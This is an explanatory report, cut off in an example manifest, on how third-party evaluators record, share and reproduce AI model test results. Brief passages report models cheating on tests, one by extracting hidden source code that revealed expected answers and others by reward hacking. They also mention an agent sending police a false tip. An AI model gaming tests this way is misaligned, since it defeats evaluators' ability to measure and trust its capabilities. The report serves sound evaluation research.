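# Reproducibility bundles and evaluation agreements for third-party evaluators of AI models

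## Outside evaluators and what each party needs to protect

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model but is neither its developer nor its customer. In these tests, called evaluations, the evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and examines its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying, and some examine the developer's safety procedures, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

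Developers evaluate their own models before release. Outside evaluators add the judgement of people who do not have to sell the model, and sometimes knowledge the developer lacks. A state body, for example, can draw on national security information. But outside evaluators cannot yet certify that a model is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay written before the institute was renamed in February 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute judged the science too young for evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. Evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 said much the same.

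### Who the evaluators are

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. It still gets deep access. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), AISI staff ran three OpenAI models, with cyber safeguards switched off, against a simulated company network called Zero Energy that has no deliberately planted way in.

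The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI after an executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks including voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the centre had $10 million a year and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders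 have little to check.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which leads the technical work, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board that handles policy and international relations. The institute focuses on testing across languages and on testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps using software tools. It and Korea's institute have tested whether agents leak data during routine tasks.

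The nonprofits tend to specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Transluce builds tools for reading what agents did. According to its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, one of these tools, Docent, has had users at more than 25 organisations, including METR and several developers. Apollo Research looks for scheming, roughly a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but commits itself to a stated public purpose. Ordinary companies also do this work, including the security firm Irregular, which published its own figures for the same OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

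### From a test item to a published figure

An evaluation run scores a model on a set of test items. Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model finds faults in computer networks, and its staff have written 100 problems to test it. Most real runs are more complicated than this example.

Each test item holds a task and whatever the marker needs to mark it. Item 37 consists of a page of error messages from a failing router, a request to find the fault and propose a repair, and a rubric, which is the list of points that a good answer must contain. Here the rubric has two points: two machines share one address, and one of them needs a new one. The institute has kept all 100 items private, so they form a held-out set. If the items were on the open web, the model might have met them in training, and a correct answer to item 37 could come from memory. Contamination is the term for this: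 the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data, or within its reach during the test. (Test writers often add a canary string, a unique random string that lets developers find such material and filter it out.)

The item reaches the model through a harness, the software around the model during a test, which consists of prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. For item 37, the harness adds a paragraph of instructions, lets the model run up to ten commands on a practice machine, tries again if the connection drops, and stops after twenty minutes. AISI calls much of this "scaffolding". Its staff adjust it because better prompts or tools may let a model do things it can't do alone. The model passed item 37, but it might well have failed with a limit of five commands.

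One product name can cover several successive versions of a model, so the institute has to record which fixed version, or snapshot, it tested and which safeguards were active. AISI asks developers for both the variant they intend to release and a "helpful-only" variant that answers any request, harmful or not. The two may score very differently on the same items, so AISI warns that its Zero Energy results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as in public deployment.

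For each attempt at an item, the harness writes a transcript that records the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. The evaluation log is the file that holds all 100 transcripts, along with the settings, scores and errors. Agents have made transcripts more important. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may look correct at the final check even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way, and only the full sequence of steps would reveal the mistake.

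The institute then has to score the answers. A simple script is enough when the answer is a fixed piece of text, as in "capture the flag" exercises, where an agent has to find a string hidden in a target computer. Item 37 calls for free prose, so the institute gives the rubric to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. Judge models make mistakes, so AISI calibrates its own against marks from human experts. Singapore's and Canada's institutes have worked together on whether judge models mark consistently across languages.

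In a hypothetical 100-item test, the judge model passes 61 answers and fails 33, the tested model refuses 4 items, and 2 attempts crash because the practice machine runs out of memory. The institute can report 61% of all items, 62% if it leaves out the crashes, or 65% if it leaves out the refusals too. If human experts reread the 61 passes and overturn 5, the first figure drops to 56%. These are ordinary decisions that involve no cheating, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which ones the institute made.

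Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its Zero Energy runs, while GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure problem. GPT-6 Astra's success rate is therefore 100% if the interrupted run is excluded and 92% if it counts as a failure. AISI also disclosed that a misconfiguration had given both models more access at the start than the researchers intended. That matters a good deal for interpreting the result, and readers know about it only because AISI chose to report it.

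Anyone who wants to check the invented 61% therefore needs much more than the number. In this report, a "reproducibility bundle" is the set of files and records that lets another qualified team re-score, re-run or rebuild an evaluation. No established standard goes by that name. What an evaluator can put into a bundle depends largely on the evaluation agreement, the contract or memorandum that sets what the evaluator may access, keep, share and publish.

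### What each party wants to keep private

Developers guard the model's weights above all. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, such as the model's architecture and training methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need, with weights and training data protected. Developers also need to protect customer data, which is more pressing with the embedded evaluators of the 2026 agreements, outsiders who work inside a developer's systems with nearly as much access as an employee.

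The developer's claim can also cover material that the evaluator produced. In contract excerpts appended to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), confidential information includes unreleased models, their versions and snapshots, their outputs, any work that the evaluator created by using them, and the terms of the agreement. Under such a clause, all 100 transcripts of the invented run would be confidential while the tested version was unreleased, unless the developer gave written permission. Even the existence of a test can be sensitive. AISI uses code names for each main company and each pre-deployment exercise.

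Evaluators protect their test items, answers and methods. Good items are expensive to produce. Experts curated the 600 chemistry questions in DualChem, which CAISSI and the company Scale AI released in October 2026, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the test is trustworthy only while its data is held out. Evaluators expose items when they publish them, and also when they send them to a model on the developer's servers. They therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers after serving them. OpenAI says it provided this for GPT-5 "where needed".

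Evaluators still have to trust a developer that promises not to store their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of developers, has tried a technical alternative in a pilot with Google. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Evaluators also need to protect their methods. AISI wants to share enough for developers to trust its results without revealing its full testing methodology. It does not explain the danger, but presumably a developer who knew exactly how the testers probe for a weakness could train a model to do well on the test without fixing the weakness.

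The public has an interest in keeping hazardous content restricted. AISI's staff handle information on how people can misuse AI systems, draw out harmful capabilities and remove safeguards. A transcript of a model breaking into a well-defended network is evidence of the capability, but it may also serve as instructions. The public also has an interest in disclosure, because it bears the risk if a developer's safety claim is wrong, and it cannot judge a claim that no outsider has been able to examine.

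Individuals want their personal data kept private, but evaluations can collect it in several ways. AISI suggests that testers could simulate inexperienced users by taking prompts directly from such users' recorded conversations with AI systems. Some studies compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help, which produces records of the participants. Agents on live systems may encounter anyone. The Associated Press mentions one that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and a full transcript of such an episode could easily contain real names. These people are usually not parties to the evaluation agreement, so they have no say in its terms.

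These interests conflict because the records needed to check a result are often the ones that one party wants withheld. A bundle and an agreement have to manage that conflict. The invented run gives rise to it as follows.

| Record | What a checker can do with it | Who has a reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and rubrics | Judge whether the items measure the skill; mark the answers again | The evaluator, to prevent contamination; the public, if the content is hazardous |
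| Harness code and prompts | Run the test again under the same conditions | The evaluator, to protect its methods; the developer, if the code contains its private tools |
| Access to the snapshot | Confirm that the same model gives similar results | The developer, above all before release |
| Transcripts | See why each answer passed or failed; find faults in the set-up | All of them: developer, evaluator, public and individuals |
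| Judge model's instructions and scores | Score again with another judge model or with experts | The evaluator, because they reveal the answers |
| Counts of refusals, crashes and exclusions | Work out whether 61%, 62% or 65% is the fair figure | Rarely anyone with a strong reason, though a broad contract may cover them |

Transcripts are the hardest records to share because they are the most informative and every party has some reason to withhold them. Redaction, the removal of specified information before a record is shared, helps only partly. If the institute blanks out the error messages and the rubric in item 37, a checker sees a pass mark next to an answer but cannot tell whether the answer deserved it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that perfect reproducibility may be infeasible where the techniques would reveal sensitive information or where the necessary infrastructure cannot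 be shared securely. The counts in the last row are easy to release and answer a surprising number of questions, so omitting them from a report is hard to justify.

For now the parties settle most of this by negotiation, with unequal power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then received only four days. From January 2028, an Illinois statute will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. But a compliance audit is different from a test of a model's capabilities, and a summary provides much less detail than an evaluation log.

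## Deciding what counts as reproducing a result

Reproducing a test score can mean marking the original answers again, running the model again, rebuilding the test or writing new questions. These checks catch different errors and need different records, so the parties to an evaluation agreement should settle which one they mean before anyone argues about whether a result was reproduced.

### Four ways to check a score

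Re-scoring the stored transcripts is the check that takes the fewest resources. The checker marks the model's existing answers again, perhaps with a better rubric, another judge model or human experts. In the invented 100-item network test, the experts overturned 5 of the 61 passes this way. Re-scoring can expose a wrong answer key, a lenient judge, an undisclosed exclusion or a model that cheated. It can't show whether the model would give the same answers again, because the checker doesn't rerun the model.

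It can still change a result greatly. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success probability against human task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Before fitting the curve, METR searches for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the flagged runs.

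When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers found many cheating attempts. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The same runs give a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are discarded (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

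METR had similar trouble with an earlier model, GPT-5.4, which joined its public list in April 2026. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's first estimate for the model was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had scored through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Once METR discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who sees only the final estimate cannot tell that the reviewers' judgement removed more than half of the first one, and needs the list of disqualified runs to dispute that judgement.

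Re-running means putting the same code and items through the same snapshot again. This shows how far the score moves by chance, and whether the code works on somebody else's machine. But a re-run repeats any mistakes in the test. If the rubric for item 37 names the wrong fault, both runs will mark item 37 wrongly, and the matching scores will look like confirmation. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by Princeton University researchers to draft American guidance on automated tests, describes grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The errors made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task, and running τ-bench again with the same answer key would have produced the same false impression.

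In a rebuild, the second team writes its own harness from the written description, ideally without looking at the original code. If it gets a similar score, the result probably doesn't depend on a bug or a lucky phrase in the first team's software. Phrasing matters more than one might expect. The Princeton researchers found that agents often cope with real faults, such as a connection that times out, yet fail when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either team may have made a mistake, or the description may have left out something that both teams thought too obvious to mention.

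The remaining check is to test the same claim with new items. If the institute says that a model can find faults in networks, the model ought to find faults in networks that the institute's 100 problems don't cover. New items can reveal contamination, which the other checks mostly miss because they use the same 100 problems. But it is difficult to make the new items as hard as the old ones. NIST's *New Report* describes an analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, in which the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. A lower score on new items could therefore be due to contamination or to harder items. Giving both sets to several models is one way to distinguish these explanations. If all the models score ten points lower on the new set, it is probably harder, but if only one model's score drops, contamination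 is the better guess.

### Why identical settings give different answers

Re-running an evaluation usually doesn't give exactly the same score. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. METR saw something similar with GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 33 items in a 100-item test behaved like coin tosses and the other 67 never changed, the scores from two runs under identical conditions would differ by six points or more about one time in six.

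The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. With an agent, one different token early on can lead to a different command and then a different response from the practice machine. After a few steps, the two attempts may have little in common.

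Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, a model on a developer's servers often gives different outputs for the same prompt because of rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add. This usually makes no visible difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the text diverges from there. The evaluator can't control the batch size, because it depends on who else is using the service at that moment.

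Developers also change the serving configuration (the software and hardware that run the model) without changing the model's weights. Scores can shift when a developer switches to a less precise number format, changes how long the model reasons by default, or adds a safety filter. Before METR tests a model whose weights are public, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model stably and correctly, which suggests that not all do.

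A repeat may also use a different snapshot without anyone noticing, because the product name is the same. AISI found that a newer snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks like Zero Energy). No model had completed that range before.

If a judge model marks the answers, the marking varies too, because the judge's output involves sampling and its developer may withdraw it, leaving the evaluator with a stricter or more lenient replacement. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government institutes, asks evaluators to give the judge's version and prompt. It also warns that a judge counting refusals may misclassify answers systematically, which is worse than random error because more runs won't average it out. To find out whether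 the judge or the tested model caused a change, the checker can have each judge mark both sets of transcripts. If the old judge is no longer available, human experts can mark a sample from each set.

### Harness and budget

Evaluators also choose how much help and computing time to give a model, and those choices can affect the score far more than rounding does. OpenAI reports that in AISI's cyber range evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget AISI tried. A second team that stopped at 10 million tokens to save money might get a much lower score from the same snapshot, even if neither team made an error.

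The harness has similar effects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a method of condensing a long history so that the model keeps the parts it needs. A rebuilt harness without compaction would make the model look weaker. (OpenAI has an interest here, since it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The advice seems sound anyway.)

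Whether a different score counts against the original result depends on what the original evaluator claimed. If the claim is that one model outperforms another, the harness and budget need to stay fixed, including in the repeat. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new test software, it retested models under the new set-up to keep their figures comparable. If the claim is about the most a model can do, the second team should be free to build a better harness. A higher score then shows that the first figure was only a lower bound, but a lower score from a weaker harness shows very little.

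A result can be reproduced and still be wrong, and this risk is greatest for claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. Faithful re-runs with a poor harness would all support such a claim, even if a single run with a good harness could overturn it.

### Comparing 83 with 77

AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose a second team re-runs the same 100 questions on the same snapshot and gets 77 right.

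The simplest comparison treats the runs as two unrelated samples. Across both runs, 160 of 200 attempts passed, or 80%. If the true rate is 80% in both runs, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or about 0.057. The observed difference of 0.06 is therefore about 1.06 standard errors (z ≈ 1.06). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 29% of the time. By convention, a difference needs a z of at least 1.96 to count as statistically significant.

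But the runs are related, because both used the same questions. A paired comparison uses both results for each question. Suppose 73 questions passed both times, 13 failed both times, 10 went from pass to fail, and 4 went from fail to pass. Only the 14 that changed are evidence about whether the model got worse. If it didn't, each of the 14 was as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 is 2 × (1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) / 2¹⁴, or about 0.18. This is an exact McNemar test, and here it gives no strong evidence of a change.

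The same totals could have come from 6 losses and no gains. The probability would then be 2/64, or about 0.03, which most researchers would take as evidence that something had changed. Two percentages aren't enough to judge a re-run, so the checker needs the result for every item.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained. The 74–89% interval is for generalized accuracy and allows for luck in which questions were chosen, which makes it the wrong interval for deciding whether 77 reproduces 83. It is too wide for a re-run, because the questions are the same and that luck plays no part. If the second test has 100 new questions, the interval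 is too narrow, because the second score has a sampling error of its own. A model with no change in ability could then easily score anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

How much a score should change in a re-run also depends on the kind of question. Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a larger population. Evaluators can use it to divide the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives an example from two tasks in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently,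 but their results varied more from one table question to another. Re-running the same questions should therefore change the logic score more, while a fresh set of questions should change the table score more. The method needs more assumptions than a simple average, though it also offers some ways to check them.

Small tests can also miss real changes. Suppose that a model's true pass rate has dropped from 80% to 75%, and that the checkers want an 80% chance of detecting the drop with two unpaired runs. Each run then needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² items, or roughly 1,090. With 100 items per run, the chance of detecting the drop is only about one in seven. Pairing the runs reduces the requirement to about 440 items if the results for 14% of items change between runs, as in the example. Many evaluations of agents have far fewer tasks than that, so evaluators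 who run them probably shouldn't expect to confirm differences of a few points.

### Fixing a tolerance before the repeat

A probability of 0.18 means that chance could explain the gap between the two runs, not that the runs agree. If a test is small enough, chance can explain almost any gap. To say that a result reproduced, the teams have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the real difference is smaller. They should write down this tolerance before the repeat, along with the type of check, the number of attempts per item, and how they will treat refusals, crashes and cheating.

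The tolerance should depend on the decision that the score will inform. If a developer will add safeguards when a model passes 80% of the network problems, and the model scores 83%, an error of five points could reverse the decision. If the threshold were 50%, an error of ten points would not change the decision, so a looser tolerance would be enough. The teams also need to know how much scores normally vary between runs, which the first team can measure by running the original test several times. If its own scores range over six points, it makes little sense to require a single repeat to come within two.

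Once the teams have agreed on a tolerance, they compare it with a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores. In the paired example, the second score is 6 points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference is −6 ± 1.96 × √(14 − 6²/100), or about −13 to +1 points. The result has reproduced if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and has not if the whole interval lies outside it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, so the comparison is inconclusive and the teams need more items or more attempts. If a team chose its tolerance after seeing the score of 77, it could pick 15 points and report that the same data reproduced the result.

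Re-scoring allows a much stricter standard. When a fixed script marks stored transcripts, the tolerance should be zero, because any difference means someone changed the script or the files. When a new judge model does the scoring, a minimum rate of agreement on individual answers makes more sense, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total score.

### A proposal to require reproducible safety claims

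None of this helps if outsiders can't get the material to repeat a test. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (NeurIPS is a major machine learning conference), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is worst for the claims with the highest stakes. They say an ordinary paper on image recognition usually comes with code, weights and a fixed test set, while a claim that an outside team found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons may come as a few paragraphs of prose with no protocol. They call this an "evidential inversion".

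Part of their evidence is the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with test data. They also cite Claude Mythos Preview, which was released with a public risk assessment and independent evaluations, but Anthropic redacted key sections, and outsiders still can't reproduce the safety claims. They argue more broadly that reproducibility falls as the stakes rise. This is plausible, but it rests on their own grading of five types of claim, and nobody has measured it as a correlation.

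Their rule would cover papers that claim a highly capable model is safe enough, adequately protected or below some threshold of danger, but not papers that only report a benchmark score. Authors would list each safety claim and state which model snapshot they tested, the environment and components they used, and the uncertainty. They would then choose one of three levels of disclosure for each claim, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

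| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, rubrics, data or substitutes, version identifiers and instructions for a re-run | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary that justifies the redactions | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
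| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only, never a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

The conference would start with five questions on its existing author checklist. In the second year it would try out a confidential panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. In the third year it would introduce labels on accepted papers and penalties, up to rejection, for authors who claim secrecy in bad faith.

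The most obvious of the five objections that Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that some safety evidence is too dangerous to release. They reply that confidential review doesn't require release, and that medical ethics boards and classified research already work this way. This answers most of the objection, but they accept that if nobody outside can inspect a live weapons test, the test can't support a claim of safety in a NeurIPS paper, however well it was done.

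The paper has a weaker answer to the objection that companies don't need NeurIPS. Developers can put their claims in their own reports, where no conference checklist applies, and METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol figures on its own website. The paper argues that companies want the prestige of peer review and that regulators give peer-reviewed findings more weight. That may be true of some research papers, but it seems less likely to hold for a safety report that a company has to finish by launch day. To the related objection that stricter rules would drive companies away from the conference, the paper answers that a company's inability to meet even the controlled standard is itself information about its claim. But readers would get that information only if the company submitted the paper.

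Another objection is that a result can reproduce perfectly in the laboratory and still fail to predict how a model behaves in public use. The paper accepts this and relies on the scope statement to make this limit clear. The last objection is that few people are qualified to be reviewers, many of them have ties to the companies, and any of them could leak information. The paper proposes fixed terms, access logs and withdrawal from cases that involve recent collaborators. The main text limits the panel to academics without company ties and staff of government institutes. An appendix also admits people from evaluators such as METR, provided that no single developer supplies most of the organisation's money. People from these evaluators may well be the best qualified, but some would be judging claims that rest on tests like their own.

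The panel would also do somewhat less than the proposal's title suggests. The proposal budgets 40 to 60 hours per paper across all members, which is enough to read the protocol and re-score a sample but hardly enough to rebuild a test. In its invented example, the panel finds that the judge model disagreed with most human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the paper's threshold calculation did not account for this error. The panel still finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, with caveats. The paper would be labeled "Confidentially Reviewed", and readers would have to consult the panel's statement to learn whether anyone had run the model again.

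## What to put in a reproducibility bundle

For the invented 100-item network test, a reproducibility bundle would be a folder containing the test items, code, logs and a manifest, which is a short index of every file and setting. Saving all this during a run takes little effort, but it may be impossible to reconstruct a month later. The evaluator should therefore collect everything first and decide afterwards who may see which part.

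Three documents give the main guidance on what to record. The most detailed for outside evaluators is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, also called the AAIMES Network, has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on the second document, NIST AI 800-2, which is American guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The July document still links to that draft, and no final version seems to have replaced it. The third document is OpenAI's playbook of May 2026, which mostly covers what a published report should include.

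### The model and its settings

The bundle has to give the snapshot's exact name, so that a second team doesn't test a newer one by mistake. It also needs the dates of the runs and the name of the provider, the company whose servers ran the model. Two providers can serve the same weights with different input length limits or numerical precision, and the International Network warns that the model's capabilities may then differ materially.

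*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared file format and a public database for evaluation results. The researchers used the format to compare official records from HELM, a collection of tests run at Stanford, with their own re-runs of three models on fourteen of those tests. On one reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and scored zero, while the re-run produced real answers and a low but nonzero score. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model was served, and add that when a record lacks serving details, the exact cause of a mismatch may remain unknown.

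The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the task. If the original prompt mentioned a limit of ten commands and the second team's prompt doesn't, the model may waste commands in the second team's run. Saving the evaluator's own prompt file may not be enough, so the safest record is the complete text that the model received. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the test, the harness and the provider can each add instructions, which can make it hard to work out exactly what an agent received. In one case they cite, a test's instructions about when to decline a question conflicted with the harness's prompts, and accuracy fell.

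The test recorded 4 refusals in 100 items, and a reader who doesn't know whether a safeguard such as a filter was on can't tell whether they came from the model or the filter. The International Network asks evaluators to say whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and describe any attempts to get around them.

The remaining model settings are the temperature, the maximum length of an answer, and the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. If the bundle omits them, the second team gets the provider's current defaults. Omitting the length limit can badly distort the results, because a default that is too low cuts off long answers before they reach the solution, and the judge fails them.

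### The test and its software

The bundle should include the harness code and a list of the tools the harness gave the model. Batzner and colleagues note that LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because the testers used different harnesses. A second team can't correct for a different harness by adding a fixed number of points, because the effect can vary by model. On CORE-Bench Hard, replacing the standard harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised accuracy for one version of Claude Opus and lowered it for another. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%.

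The budget covers tokens, commands, time and attempts. Each limit needs a number and a definition that settles, for example, whether a command that times out counts toward it. OpenAI asks for turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost, and suggests that reports also consider the expected cost of a successful attempt. If an attack succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, the expected cost of a success is $40 / 0.05, or $800, which many attackers could afford. A report that gave only the 5% success rate would make the model look much less dangerous.

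The bundle should contain the test items themselves and a version number for the set. The International Network recommends three-part numbers such as 1.4.0, where the first part changes when the design changes significantly, the second when someone adds or adjusts material, and the third when someone fixes a bug. But a version number may not reflect every change. When Batzner and colleagues re-ran HELM's Entity-Matching test from the official recipe, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows of the source data. The recipe therefore selected different examples, and the two runs had none in common.

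A container image is a packaged copy of the operating system, programs and files that an agent works with. Without it, a second team has to reinstall the software and will probably get newer versions, in which someone may have fixed the fault that the agent was meant to find. The image can also contain accidental clues that the model is being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes how error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers only noticed later that this had revealed the test to the model. A second team that rebuilt the environment with different folder names would have unknowingly removed the clue.

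The code commit is the identifier that version-control software gives to one exact state of the code. Without it, a second team will probably download the latest code, including any fixes made since the original run. The commit doesn't include changes that a programmer made locally but didn't commit, so the evaluator should commit everything before the final run.

### Scores, logs and exclusions

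The scoring rules include the answer key or rubrics, how to score refusals and crashes, and how to combine repeated attempts into one score. If a model has a 60% chance of passing an item on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of passing at least once in five attempts and an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of passing all five times. Evaluators publish both figures, under the confusingly similar names pass@5 and pass^5, respectively.

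Two scores may not be comparable even when the measure has the same name. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for Llama-2-7B with two common programs and got 5.47 from one and 8.79 from the other. The total prediction error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. A reader who thought the scores came from two different models would conclude that the first was much better.

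If a judge model marked the answers, the bundle needs the judge's version, settings and full prompt, and a sample of answers that humans have marked. Without the human sample, a second team whose own judge gives different marks can't tell which judge is too strict. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the judge's input and decision for each answer.

The logs are the most useful part of the bundle. The International Network asks evaluators to keep the task logs, which record what the tested model did, and the judge logs. Without them, nobody can re-score the original answers, and every question about the result requires a new run. Removing personal data later can make a log less useful, so the evaluator needs to record what was removed.

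The bundle needs a list of excluded runs, with the reason for excluding each one. If the institute ran the test three times and published the best score, the files from the best run would not show that there were two others. The International Network recommends tagging every log as a debugging, development or final run, and recording which settings the evaluators tried and discarded.

The bundle should also show which items the evaluators used while improving their prompts, because a score on those items will tend to be too high. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, this split makes the final score much less precise. If a 100-item test is scored on all its items, the 95% margin of error around a score of 61% is about 10 points either way, but if it is scored on only 25, the margin is about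 19. The International Network adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more.

The last item is the analysis code, the script that turns the logs into the published figure. Running it on the stored logs should give exactly 61. Without the script, a second team that counts 62 has to guess whether the institute left out the crashes or made an arithmetic mistake.

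### A manifest for one run

Here is what the manifest for the invented test might look like. The hashes, which are shortened here, are also invented.

```
bundle: netfaults-final          bundle version: 1.0.1
run date: 2026-09-14             purpose: final run

MODEL
snapshot: example-4-2026-08-30   provider: developer's own servers
system prompt: system.txt        sha256: 7c1e09ab...
safeguards: input and output filters off
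temperature: 1.0                 reasoning effort: high
maximum answer: 32,000 tokens

TEST AND SOFTWARE
items: netfaults 1.4.0           file: items.jsonl
                                 sha256: 51d0f3c8...
harness: 2.3.1                   commit: 9f3c2e7
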